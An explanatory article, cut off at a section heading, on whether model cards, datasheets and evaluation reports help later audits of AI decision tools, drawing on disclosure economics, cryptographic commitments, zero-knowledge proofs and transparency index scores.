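# Can voluntary disclosure by AI developers support later independent audits?

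## What developers publish and what an audit needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan or bail. These are decisions that materially affect a person's job, credit, housing, health care, benefits or liberty. Each system uses a model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. The company that builds the system (the developer) often sells it to another organisation that uses it (the deployer). The people it scores rarely see how it works, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from documents that the developer chose to write.

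Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed beforehand. Those criteria might come from a statute, an industry standard or the developer's own claims, and the choice of criteria can change the verdict. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, failed one test of racial fairness and passed another. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms were more common for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that auditors can draw opposite conclusions from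 the same data when nobody has chosen the measure beforehand.

Disclosure is information that a developer or deployer publishes or hands over. Access is an auditor's ability to query, inspect or run the system or its data. Someone who reads a published accuracy figure learns what the developer measured, but an auditor with access can repeat the measurement or measure something the developer left out. X, formerly Twitter, released the architecture of its recommendation system, meaning the components and how they fit together, without the numbers the model had learned. According to Cen and Alur, readers could see that X drew half of a user's content from accounts the user followed. Readers could not work out how the system would treat a particular post, because models with the same architecture can behave very differently.

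Disclosure is voluntary when no law or regulator requires it, so the same kind of document can be voluntary for one employer and mandatory for another. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires some employers to publish the results of a bias test, which other employers may publish by choice.

A hypothetical company sells a résumé-screening tool. It trained the tool's model on the résumés of people whom earlier clients had hired or rejected. The tool gives each new résumé a score between 0 and 1, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. The company has published a two-page description of the model. One client runs the tool on 380 applicants, and a year later a rejected woman complains of sex discrimination. An auditor then has to find out what happened, starting from what the company published.

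### The usual documents

The two-page description is probably a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They mainly wanted developers to report disaggregated results, meaning test scores for each group of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men.

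A good card for the résumé tool would name the version, give "ranking applicants for office jobs" as the intended use, warn against using the scores for promotions, and report accuracy separately for men and women. The template requires less detail about the training data, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged "may not be possible to provide in practice" because it may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, they asked for basic details such as each group's share of the data. They also wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely that standards would soon be tight enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party auditing.

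Information about the data belongs in a separate document, the dataset description. The best-known form is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what uses it suits, how it is distributed and who maintains it. If the data concern people, the questions also cover whether those people were notified, whether and in what words they consented, and whether they could later withdraw consent. An early draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but product teams at two large technology companies tended to skip it, so Gebru and colleagues moved the questions into the other sections. After outside lawyers advised on the wording, the researchers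 also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones from which a reader might infer it. They state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

The third common document is the evaluation report, which describes the test questions or cases a developer used, the scoring and the results, usually at greater length than a card. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, often publish these reports with a major release. The reports matter for consequential decisions because many decision tools run on a general-purpose model from another company. If the résumé tool is one of them, its vendor may know little more about the underlying model than the public does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that developers of proprietary systems did most of the evaluation in-house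 and were selective about which methods and outcomes they disclosed.

### Who does the auditing

An internal audit is performed by a company on its own product. A commissioned audit is performed by an outsider the company hires, under a contract that typically fixes the scope. An independent audit, broadly defined, is an assessment against stated criteria by someone who neither built nor uses the system. This definition doesn't specify who pays or who sets the terms, so a commissioned audit can qualify. Readers therefore need to know how an audit was funded as well as what it is called.

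Researchers use the term "third-party" differently. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, and call hired auditors "external". Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow the older convention of first-, second- and third-party audits, in which a second party is a customer checking that a supplier kept to its contract. Their third-party category includes a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. It excludes journalists and academics, whose work they value highly but treat as a different kind of oversight. A "third-party audit" of the résumé tool could therefore mean a consultant's report that the vendor paid for or a journalist's independent investigation.

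A company that pays for an audit may also control which findings are published. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a hiring-software company that engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue's involvement in publishing the results led to conflicting accounts of what the audit had shown. Auditors whom the company did not hire avoid that pressure, but they usually get less access. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams typically see everything, trusted outside auditors see part of the system under controlled conditions, and academics and civil society groups can only send inputs and see the outputs.

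### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort these arrangements into levels that have become a common reference point. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for a useful test of the résumé tool, in which the auditor submits pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's, then compares the scores. However many pairs the auditor tests, the results can't rule out a problem, because the possible résumés are practically endless and the auditor has to guess which differences to try. A woman's résumé may also differ from a man's in ways other than the name, such as a gap in employment or a women's sports team.

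White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal parameters and computations. The auditor can trace how a small change in a résumé alters the score, search systematically for inputs that make the tool fail, and retrain the model on a few new examples to reveal things it had learned that its outputs did not show. Casper and colleagues give an example about chatbots that flatter users' politics, which also applies to hiring. An auditor could train a simple classifier to guess an applicant's sex from the résumé tool's internal state. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence against one form of sex bias than any list of matched pairs, because it suggests that the internal state does not contain the information at all. If the classifier succeeds, the tool has information about sex available, and the auditor still has to find out whether the score depends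 on it.

Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. In one variant, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. This partly addresses developers' most common objection, the risk of leaks. Another way to address it is to have auditors work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

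Documentation access means that the auditor can read internal records such as data descriptions, test results and design decisions. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include source code and the training data themselves. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. Reading every internal memo does not let an auditor run a résumé through the tool, and having all the parameters does not show where the training résumés came from. Casper and colleagues count a model card as a limited form of documentation access, less informative than the full records from training and testing.

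A company's internal records can contain information that outsiders cannot observe, as a case from Facebook shows. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider watching the feed could have noticed many angry posts, but would have needed the company's files to learn how reactions were weighted.

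Cen and Alur also cite that episode, but they treat documentation as secondary. They argue that the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who has seen only the data or the procedure cannot tell how the finished model behaves. Querying the model avoids this problem, works on any design and exposes few trade secrets. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. They do not claim that it is enough, because it cannot show what the developers intended, and intent often matters under US law. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* is compatible with this position. Both papers imply that published documents are not enough without the ability to query the system. Researchers have begun to measure experimentally how much each further level of access improves an audit.

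The results of a black-box audit are certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor's queries reach the same system that scores real applicants, and if the system treats those queries as it treats real applications. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are certain to do so needs these conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. Casper and colleagues raise a milder worry, that a developer who knows the test cases could correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

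### Four questions about the résumé tool

An audit can test the tool for bias by comparing how often it selects men and women. The client's records show that it selected 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 180 women (20%). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 20/30 = 0.67. Ratios like this are group parity metrics, which compare a system's outputs or errors between two groups.

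Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails this test because it selected 30% of men, so it would have had to select at least 24% of women, or 44 women instead of 36. The raw counts matter as well as the ratio. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in about one in forty batches of applicants. If every count were halved, to 30 of 100 men and 18 of 90 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but such a gap would occur by chance about one time in nine.

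The rule may lose its official standing. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The agency later sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, remains unchanged. It covers practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) gave guidance on how it may apply to selection tools that use AI. If a plaintiff shows that a screen falls harder on one group, the employer must prove that the screen is related to the job and consistent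 with business necessity. An impact ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate a screen, but doesn't by itself establish whether the screen is unlawful.

A typical model card does not contain this number. *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that they often mentioned bias and fairness but rarely treated them in depth. Even an excellent card could not give the client's ratio, because the ratio depends on who applied and where the client set the cut-off. If the client lowers the cut-off so that 120 men and 100 women pass, the rates become 60% and 56% and the ratio rises to 0.93, although the model has not changed. An auditor therefore needs the client's log of applicants, with their scores, outcomes and sex.

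**Is it accurate here?** In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, offers a good version of this question for any hiring screen: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Performance figures are the part of a card an auditor is most likely to find. More than 90% of the cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* included evaluation metrics. But those figures describe the developer's test set, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to perform well in a setting that does not match its training or test data. A model that ranks software engineers well, for example, may do badly on nurses.

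The auditor needs external validation, a test on people and data that the developer did not use. For the résumé tool, that means testing it on the client's own applicants, with some later measure of how well they did the job. The client knows how its new employees performed but will never know how the rejected applicants would have performed, and no disclosure can fill that gap. To collect new evidence about rejected applicants, the auditor can ask experienced recruiters to rate a sample of their résumés without seeing the scores, or the client can interview a few randomly chosen low scorers.

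To judge whether the training data were lawful, an auditor needs to know where the résumés came from, what their owners agreed to, which licences applied and how long the company could keep the files. These details belong in a datasheet, and model cards mostly omit them. In practice, dataset descriptions are weakest on the same points. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that descriptions of public datasets were most complete on what the data were for and least complete on how their makers had collected and processed them, which the descriptions often didn't mention at all.

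Good results on the other questions are weak evidence that a developer obtained its data properly. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues note that it was also facing legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its photographs of faces. An auditor who suspects a similar problem with the résumé tool needs contracts, consent forms and probably the data, since a datasheet is only the company's own account.

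**Is the deployed version the tested one?** A card normally has a place for the model's version and date, so the auditor can compare the version number on the card with the one the client runs. But the company can change the model file without changing the version number. A published fingerprint of the file would let anyone check for that, but a standard card has no place for one.

The model is also only one part of the system that evaluates an applicant. In a hiring pipeline that Cen and Alur sketch, software sorts applicants into job categories, sends each category to its own algorithm, produces a score between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold to turn the score into a recommendation. A change to any of these steps can alter who gets an interview, and the client may make the change without telling the developer. Even an accurate model card may therefore describe the whole system poorly.

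### When the audit comes later

All four questions become harder to answer over time. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine what a system did, from prospective audits, which test it before release or on cases that have not yet arisen. An auditor can run a prospective audit on any working copy of the system. The rejected woman's complaint requires a retrospective audit, which depends on what evidence someone kept.

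Models change between versions, sometimes a great deal. One of the two sample cards in Mitchell and colleagues covers a Google-affiliated tool that scores online comments for "toxicity". Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", but by version 5 the developers had largely evened out the results. An audit of version 5 alone would have missed the earlier problem. The sample card shows both versions side by side, and Mitchell and colleagues urge developers to update the card with every release. An update that overwrote the old results would erase the evidence of that problem. When a tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the supplier may also retire the old version of that model on a schedule that the tool's vendor does not control.

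Logs can also disappear before an audit. Calculating the 0.67 ratio required the client's counts of how many men and women applied and how many got through. The federal selection guidelines have required US employers to keep records that permit this kind of analysis, along with the studies that justify their selection methods. The EEOC has proposed ending that requirement, separately from its plan for the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review advises employers to keep the records anyway, because an employer may need them to defend itself and because destroying them can count against it in court. That advice makes sense for an employer whose screen is sound, but one that suspects its records would show a ratio of 0.67 has a weaker motive to keep them once the requirement ends, at least until a lawsuit is in prospect.

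Privacy commitments can also limit later audits. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether they promised to delete people's data after a fixed period and how they will enforce the limit. If a company erases applicants' résumés after six months, as it promised, an auditor at month twelve will lack the data they need. The company can partly address this by keeping the scores, outcomes and group labels after deleting names and résumé text. The auditor can then still calculate the impact ratio, but can't run the old résumés through the model again.

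The loss of test sets is the easiest to overlook. An auditor can check a published accuracy figure only while the test data still exist in the form the developer used. Datasheets include questions about whether the raw data still exist, whether older versions will stay available and whether the dataset relies on outside material, such as web pages, that may disappear. According to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, answers about maintenance vary widely between repositories. Datasheets were also not designed to track versions.

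The surviving evidence is also likely to be split among several parties. For the résumé tool, the developer would hold the old model file and the test set. The client would hold the applicant log, and perhaps only its recruiters would remember where they set the cut-off that spring. A model card can place obligations on the developer but not on the client or its recruiters.

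## Theory of voluntary disclosure and of records that can be checked later

The vendor of the résumé tool chose what to include in its two-page description and could have left out a bad test result. Economists have studied this kind of decision since about 1980, mostly for ordinary sellers and buyers. In their simplest models, sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product. Auditors do not find every AI test result already published, as they would if this held for AI developers, and later models help to explain why.

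### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it. A seller with at least one apple in a box therefore does better by stating the number.

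Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose that screening tools range evenly in quality from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. At first, only developers with tools above 0.8 publish their test results. The remaining tools average 0.4 and sell at that price, so every developer with a tool between 0.4 and 0.8 would earn more by publishing. Once they publish, the average of the remaining tools drops to 0.2, and developers with tools between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to publish. This continues until only the developer of the worst tool has nothing to gain by publishing. Smith goes through the same steps with students' grades in the Stanford University lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

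Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal, but not misreport, any of them. Both proofs depend on assumptions that are more realistic for apples than for software.

The theory requires sellers to tell the truth. Grossman justified this by assuming that buyers can check any claim afterwards at no cost. An honest seller would then guarantee the claim, and buyers would ignore claims from any seller who refused to. Buyers can check the weight of a diamond, but not a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say what "best" means. A vendor's statement that its tool is fair is like the doctor's claim, while an impact ratio for a named client in a named year is closer to the diamond's weight.

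The seller must also know the product's quality, buyers must know that the seller knows it, and publishing must cost nothing. Milgrom added that buyers can detect withholding. In effect, they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which someone reading a model card cannot do.

Finally, buyers must draw the right conclusion when a developer is silent about test results, and pay less because of it. An employer loses money when a screening tool picks poor workers, but may never learn about the good applicants the tool rejected. Those applicants have the strongest interest in the missing results, but they do not buy the tool.

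Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few results. The seller then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result reported. If the résumé vendor tested its tool on ten kinds of job and its card had room for three, a careful reader would assume that the other seven results were no better than the worst of the three. But the reader would have to know that the vendor ran ten tests. Milgrom suggested, but did not develop, a model in which the buyer does not know how much data the seller has.

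Grossman concluded that governments need not require disclosure when it is free. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because it fails when disclosure is costly. He also thought disclosure laws could be useful when buyers do not know what to ask, as with a house that could have any of a thousand defects.

### When publishing has a cost

A developer may have to pay to produce and check its results, and publishing them may help its rivals. Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the model in 1983. With that cost, some firms stay silent even though buyers are fully rational. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, attributes the model's main result to this cost.

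Let quality again range evenly from 0 to 1, and let publication cost 0.2, in the same units as the price. A developer of quality x who publishes ends up with x − 0.2. One who stays silent gets the average quality of all silent developers. Call the quality at which these two amounts are equal T. Everyone below T stays silent, and their average is T/2. Therefore:

T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4.

If publishing costs 0.2, a developer at 0.6 gets 0.4 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it publishes. A developer at 0.3 would get only 0.1 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 0.2. In general, the threshold for publishing is twice the cost, and nobody publishes when the cost is 0.5 or more.

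Buyers in this model pay 0.2 for a silent developer's tool, which is what such tools are worth on average. But they can't tell a tool of quality 0.05 from one of quality 0.39, and neither can an auditor who has only the public documents.

Publication also makes the developers poorer as a group. If all of them stayed silent, the average price would be 0.5. When 60% of them pay 0.2 to publish, the average across all developers, after that cost, is 0.38. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit, before seeing its results, to never disclosing them. Disclosure may still be better for society, since the cost to the firm can be a benefit to rivals who learn from what it published.

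Critics often object that the model assumes the same disclosure cost for every firm. Smith's lecture covers later work in which the cost depends on what competitors do with the news. If the résumé vendor reports that its method beats everyone else's, rivals may give up, and the vendor gains from both the good news and the reduced competition. If it reports that software can predict who will make a good nurse, rivals may build tools for hospitals. The vendor therefore has more reason to hide the second finding, although both are good news.

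### When some developers have no results

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith presents, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore withhold it and appear to have no information.

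Suppose that 50 of 100 developers never tested their tools. Those 50 have an average quality of 0.5. Of the 50 who did test, the ones with results below some threshold T stay silent. There are 50T of them, with an average quality of T/2. Buyers see one silent group and pay its average:

(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T)

A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

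About 21 of the developers with results therefore withhold them, and another 50 have no results to disclose. Roughly three in ten of these 71 silent developers are concealing a bad result, but an outsider cannot tell which ones.

Developers can use the excuse of having no results to withhold poor ones, even when few developers lack results. If only one developer in ten has no results, those with results below 0.24 stay silent. If only one in a hundred has none, the threshold is still 0.09. If a rule made every developer run a test and made it public that each had done so, developers could no longer use this excuse. In this model, unravelling would then start again without any requirement to publish the results.

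### What the prospect of an audit changes

All these models assume truthful reporting. A later audit could help make that assumption realistic if the penalty for lying is large enough. Suppose a vendor gains $1 million in sales by overstating its accuracy, and auditors catch such overstatements 5% of the time. A penalty of F then costs the vendor 0.05 × F on average, which exceeds the $1 million gain only if F is above $20 million.

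This calculation assumes that the vendor keeps the extra sales even when auditors catch it, and that it cares only about average profit. If a court also took back the $1 million, the additional penalty would still have to exceed $19 million. A start-up with $5 million in assets could not pay either sum. To deter such a company, auditors would have to catch more than 20% of overstatements.

The 5% is the chance that an audit takes place multiplied by the chance that it finds the problem. If auditors examine one vendor in ten and detect half of the overstatements there, they catch 5% of all overstatements. Good records can lower the necessary penalty by making detection more likely. If surviving test sets and old model files allowed auditors to detect 90% instead of half, they would catch 9% of all overstatements, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $11 million.

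A penalty for false statements does nothing about silence, and audits can even encourage it. Return to the developers who pay 0.2 to publish. Suppose auditors pick a quarter of the silent ones at random and announce their true quality free of charge. The threshold equation becomes:

T − 0.2 = 0.75 × T/2 + 0.25 × T, so T = 0.53.

Developers between 0.4 and 0.53 now stay silent too, because they would rather wait for a possible audit to publicize them for free than pay to publish. Smith cites a related finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that a firm expecting a public announcement has a reason to wait. The effect depends on who bears the cost of the audit. If being audited also costs a developer 0.2, the threshold returns to 0.4, and if it costs more, more developers publish.

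Honest developers may also fear that an auditor will treat a mistake as a lie. If this fear raises the cost of publishing from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

Audits can also discourage testing. In the example where half the developers have no results, an untested developer sells at 0.41. If it could run a free test in private, it would publish a good result and hide a bad one, and would sell at 0.59 on average. If auditors always uncover hidden results, however, only untested developers stay silent, and they sell at 0.5. A developer that tests must reveal whatever it finds, so it also sells at 0.5 on average, and even a small fee for the test would deter it. An audit regime that punishes developers for hiding a known problem, but not for failing to look for one, therefore discourages testing. Buyers who insist on test results, or a law that requires testing, would counter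 this.

Grossman worried that a broad duty to disclose everything material would lead sellers to disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, leaving buyers unable to work out the product's quality from it. Sellers would do this to protect themselves, because a disappointed buyer could sue and search their records for something they had left out.

### Fixing the record at release

An audit a year after release is of little use if the developer can hand over a different model or an improved test set. A cryptographic commitment guards against such substitution. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called the file's fingerprint. Changing one character in the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

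1. On the day of release, the vendor collects the model file, the test set and the test report.
2. It adds a long random number to each file and runs the result through the hash function.
3. It publishes the strings where it cannot alter them later, such as in a dated public log, and stores the files and random numbers privately.
4. When the rejected applicant complains a year later, the auditor asks for the files and random numbers, repeats the calculation and compares the new strings with the published ones.

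If the strings match, the auditor has the original files. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be binding, so that the vendor cannot later produce a different file that matches the string, and hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the file. The random number makes the commitment hiding. If the client committed to a cut-off score such as 0.62 without a random number, anyone could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

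Clients can protect their applicant logs in the same way. If a client commits to each applicant's record separately, it can later delete one person's data and still prove that the other records are unchanged.

A fingerprint makes the loss of a file visible, although nobody can rebuild the file from it. A vendor that published a commitment to a test report at release will struggle to claim later that it never ran a test, which was the excuse that kept bad results hidden in Dye's model. The vendor could still commit to ten reports and later reveal only the best. Auditors can prevent this by asking to see every report, provided the log shows how many commitments the vendor made.

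### Proving a result without revealing the model

Opening a commitment means showing the file to someone, and developers often refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The résumé vendor could prove, for example, that the model behind the published fingerprint scores at least 90% on the auditor's test cases, while the auditor never sees the model.

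In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues credit earlier work, including Kroll's 2015 doctoral thesis, with the idea of using such proofs for audits. They made the idea work for modern neural networks, including the training stage.

The proving software writes out the computation as a grid of numbers, together with equations that the numbers must satisfy. To prove that it divided 17 by 5 correctly, the developer enters the quotient 3 and the remainder 2, and the software checks that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. A neural network requires a vast number of such checks. The software encodes them as polynomials, and because two different polynomials agree at very few points, a check at a random point exposes a false calculation almost every time. The proof is a few kilobytes long.

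Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZKAudit, has two stages. In the first, the developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data, then trains the model on the items in an order set by a public source of random numbers, so that the developer can't choose a favorable order. The developer proves that it carried out each training step correctly and publishes a commitment to the finished model. In the second stage, an outsider sends a question in the form of a program. The developer runs the program on the committed data and model, then publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

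Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds. Producing one is the expensive part, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost from cloud-computing prices:

| Question | Data | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender rank an item lower than it should? (to within 5 percentage points) | 600 samples from a film-rating dataset | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
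| Do the training data contain copyrighted images, or how do the data divide between groups? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings changed? | 900,188 film ratings, with the model trained twice | $8,456 |

The arithmetic that the proofs require lowered the image models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The comparison favors the proofs, since it sets a small film recommender against an entire corporation. The $108 also covers only computing. A demographic audit would need about as much computation as the copyright audit, but pictures of flowers have no demographic groups to compare.

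Other systems cover more of the models that companies use. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees and works well on the tables of data that lenders keep. A valid proof shows that the developer has a dataset from which the XGBoost procedure produces the committed model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system older than ZKAudit that proves a decision tree met fairness constraints during training. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that its committed model achieves a stated value on a given measure and set of texts.

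Model size remains the main obstacle. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It recommends secure hardware instead, in which a sealed part of a processor runs the model and signs a statement of what it ran. This takes much less computation, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits on request, and proofs of only a sample of outputs for systems that make decisions continuously. The rejected applicant's complaint would call for a full proof.

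### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof about the committed model does not show that the client is using it, since the vendor could pass the audit with one model and run another on its servers. Luck and colleagues describe a remedy using the example of an insurance company whose customers want to know that the audited model decided their claims. The company attaches a new proof to each decision, showing that the committed model produced it from that customer's data. The résumé vendor would need 380 such proofs for one client's applicants. These would cover the scores but not the cut-off, which the client sets.

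A proof also does not show that the data are complete or representative. The impact ratio in the client's true records is 0.67. Suppose the client deletes 30 of the 144 rejected women from the log before committing to it. The tool's selection rate for women in the log is now 36 of 150, or 24%, against 30% for men, and the ratio rises to 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The client could produce a valid proof of that figure. To catch the deletion, an auditor would need a separate count of applicants, perhaps from the website that received the applications.

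Luck and colleagues warn that a model that passes on test cases the developer already knew may not pass on new ones. Auditors can reduce this risk by drawing new test cases only after the developer has committed to the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against tampering with the training data before the developer commits to them, and that it reveals the model's architecture.

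Secrecy also limits what an auditor can find. An auditor with white-box access can follow up on anything odd they notice, but a zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to the question asked, so a problem that nobody thought to ask about stays hidden. House buyers in Grossman's example faced the same limit.

### How well the models describe real firms

The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.41 follow from the assumption that quality is spread evenly, and nobody has measured the quality of AI tools on such a scale. They illustrate how vendors can stay silent even when buyers are rational, but are not estimates of how many vendors are hiding something.

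These models fit the evidence unevenly even in finance, where researchers have tested them most. Managers often publish bad news, which they would not do if they cared only about today's share price. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the models could not explain how often companies issue bad forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or they may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Both motives could apply to an AI developer that expects to sell to the same clients for years.

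Smith suggests choosing between the models according to what managers are likely to know. When they clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file, the cost of disclosure better explains why they withhold it. Dye's model suits drug trials, because investors can't tell whether the company has the results yet. Either model could apply to a hiring-software vendor that reports no performance results.

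The share of vendors that stay silent doesn't show whether they lack test results or are withholding them because publishing is costly. If 71% of vendors publish nothing, half of all vendors may lack test results, as in the example above. But 71% would also stay silent if every vendor had tested its tool and publishing cost about 0.35. A law that required testing would lead vendors to publish many more results in the first case and no more in the second. To find out which case applies, someone would have to check the vendors' internal records for tests.

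## Counts of what AI companies publish

Outsiders seldom see such internal records, so researchers have mostly counted what companies publish. They list questions, read each company's documents and give points for each question answered. Some counts cover developers of general-purpose models, and one covers vendors that sell finished tools to local governments.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

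Since 2023, a group of researchers, many of them at Stanford University, has scored companies that build foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Their index has 100 indicators, yes-or-no questions worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses how much data it used for training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its test results and release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. This appears to be the latest edition, since *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) still used it in October 2026.

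The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report covering every indicator. Seven did so, and the researchers wrote reports for six others from public material. Two team members scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators. This correspondence raised the average score by almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

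That final average was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. A middle group consisted of Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on how much each company cares about it, because companies in the same industry made such different choices. Customers may also matter, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask questions. But four companies are a small sample, and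 one of them, Amazon, scored below the overall average.

### Why the average fell

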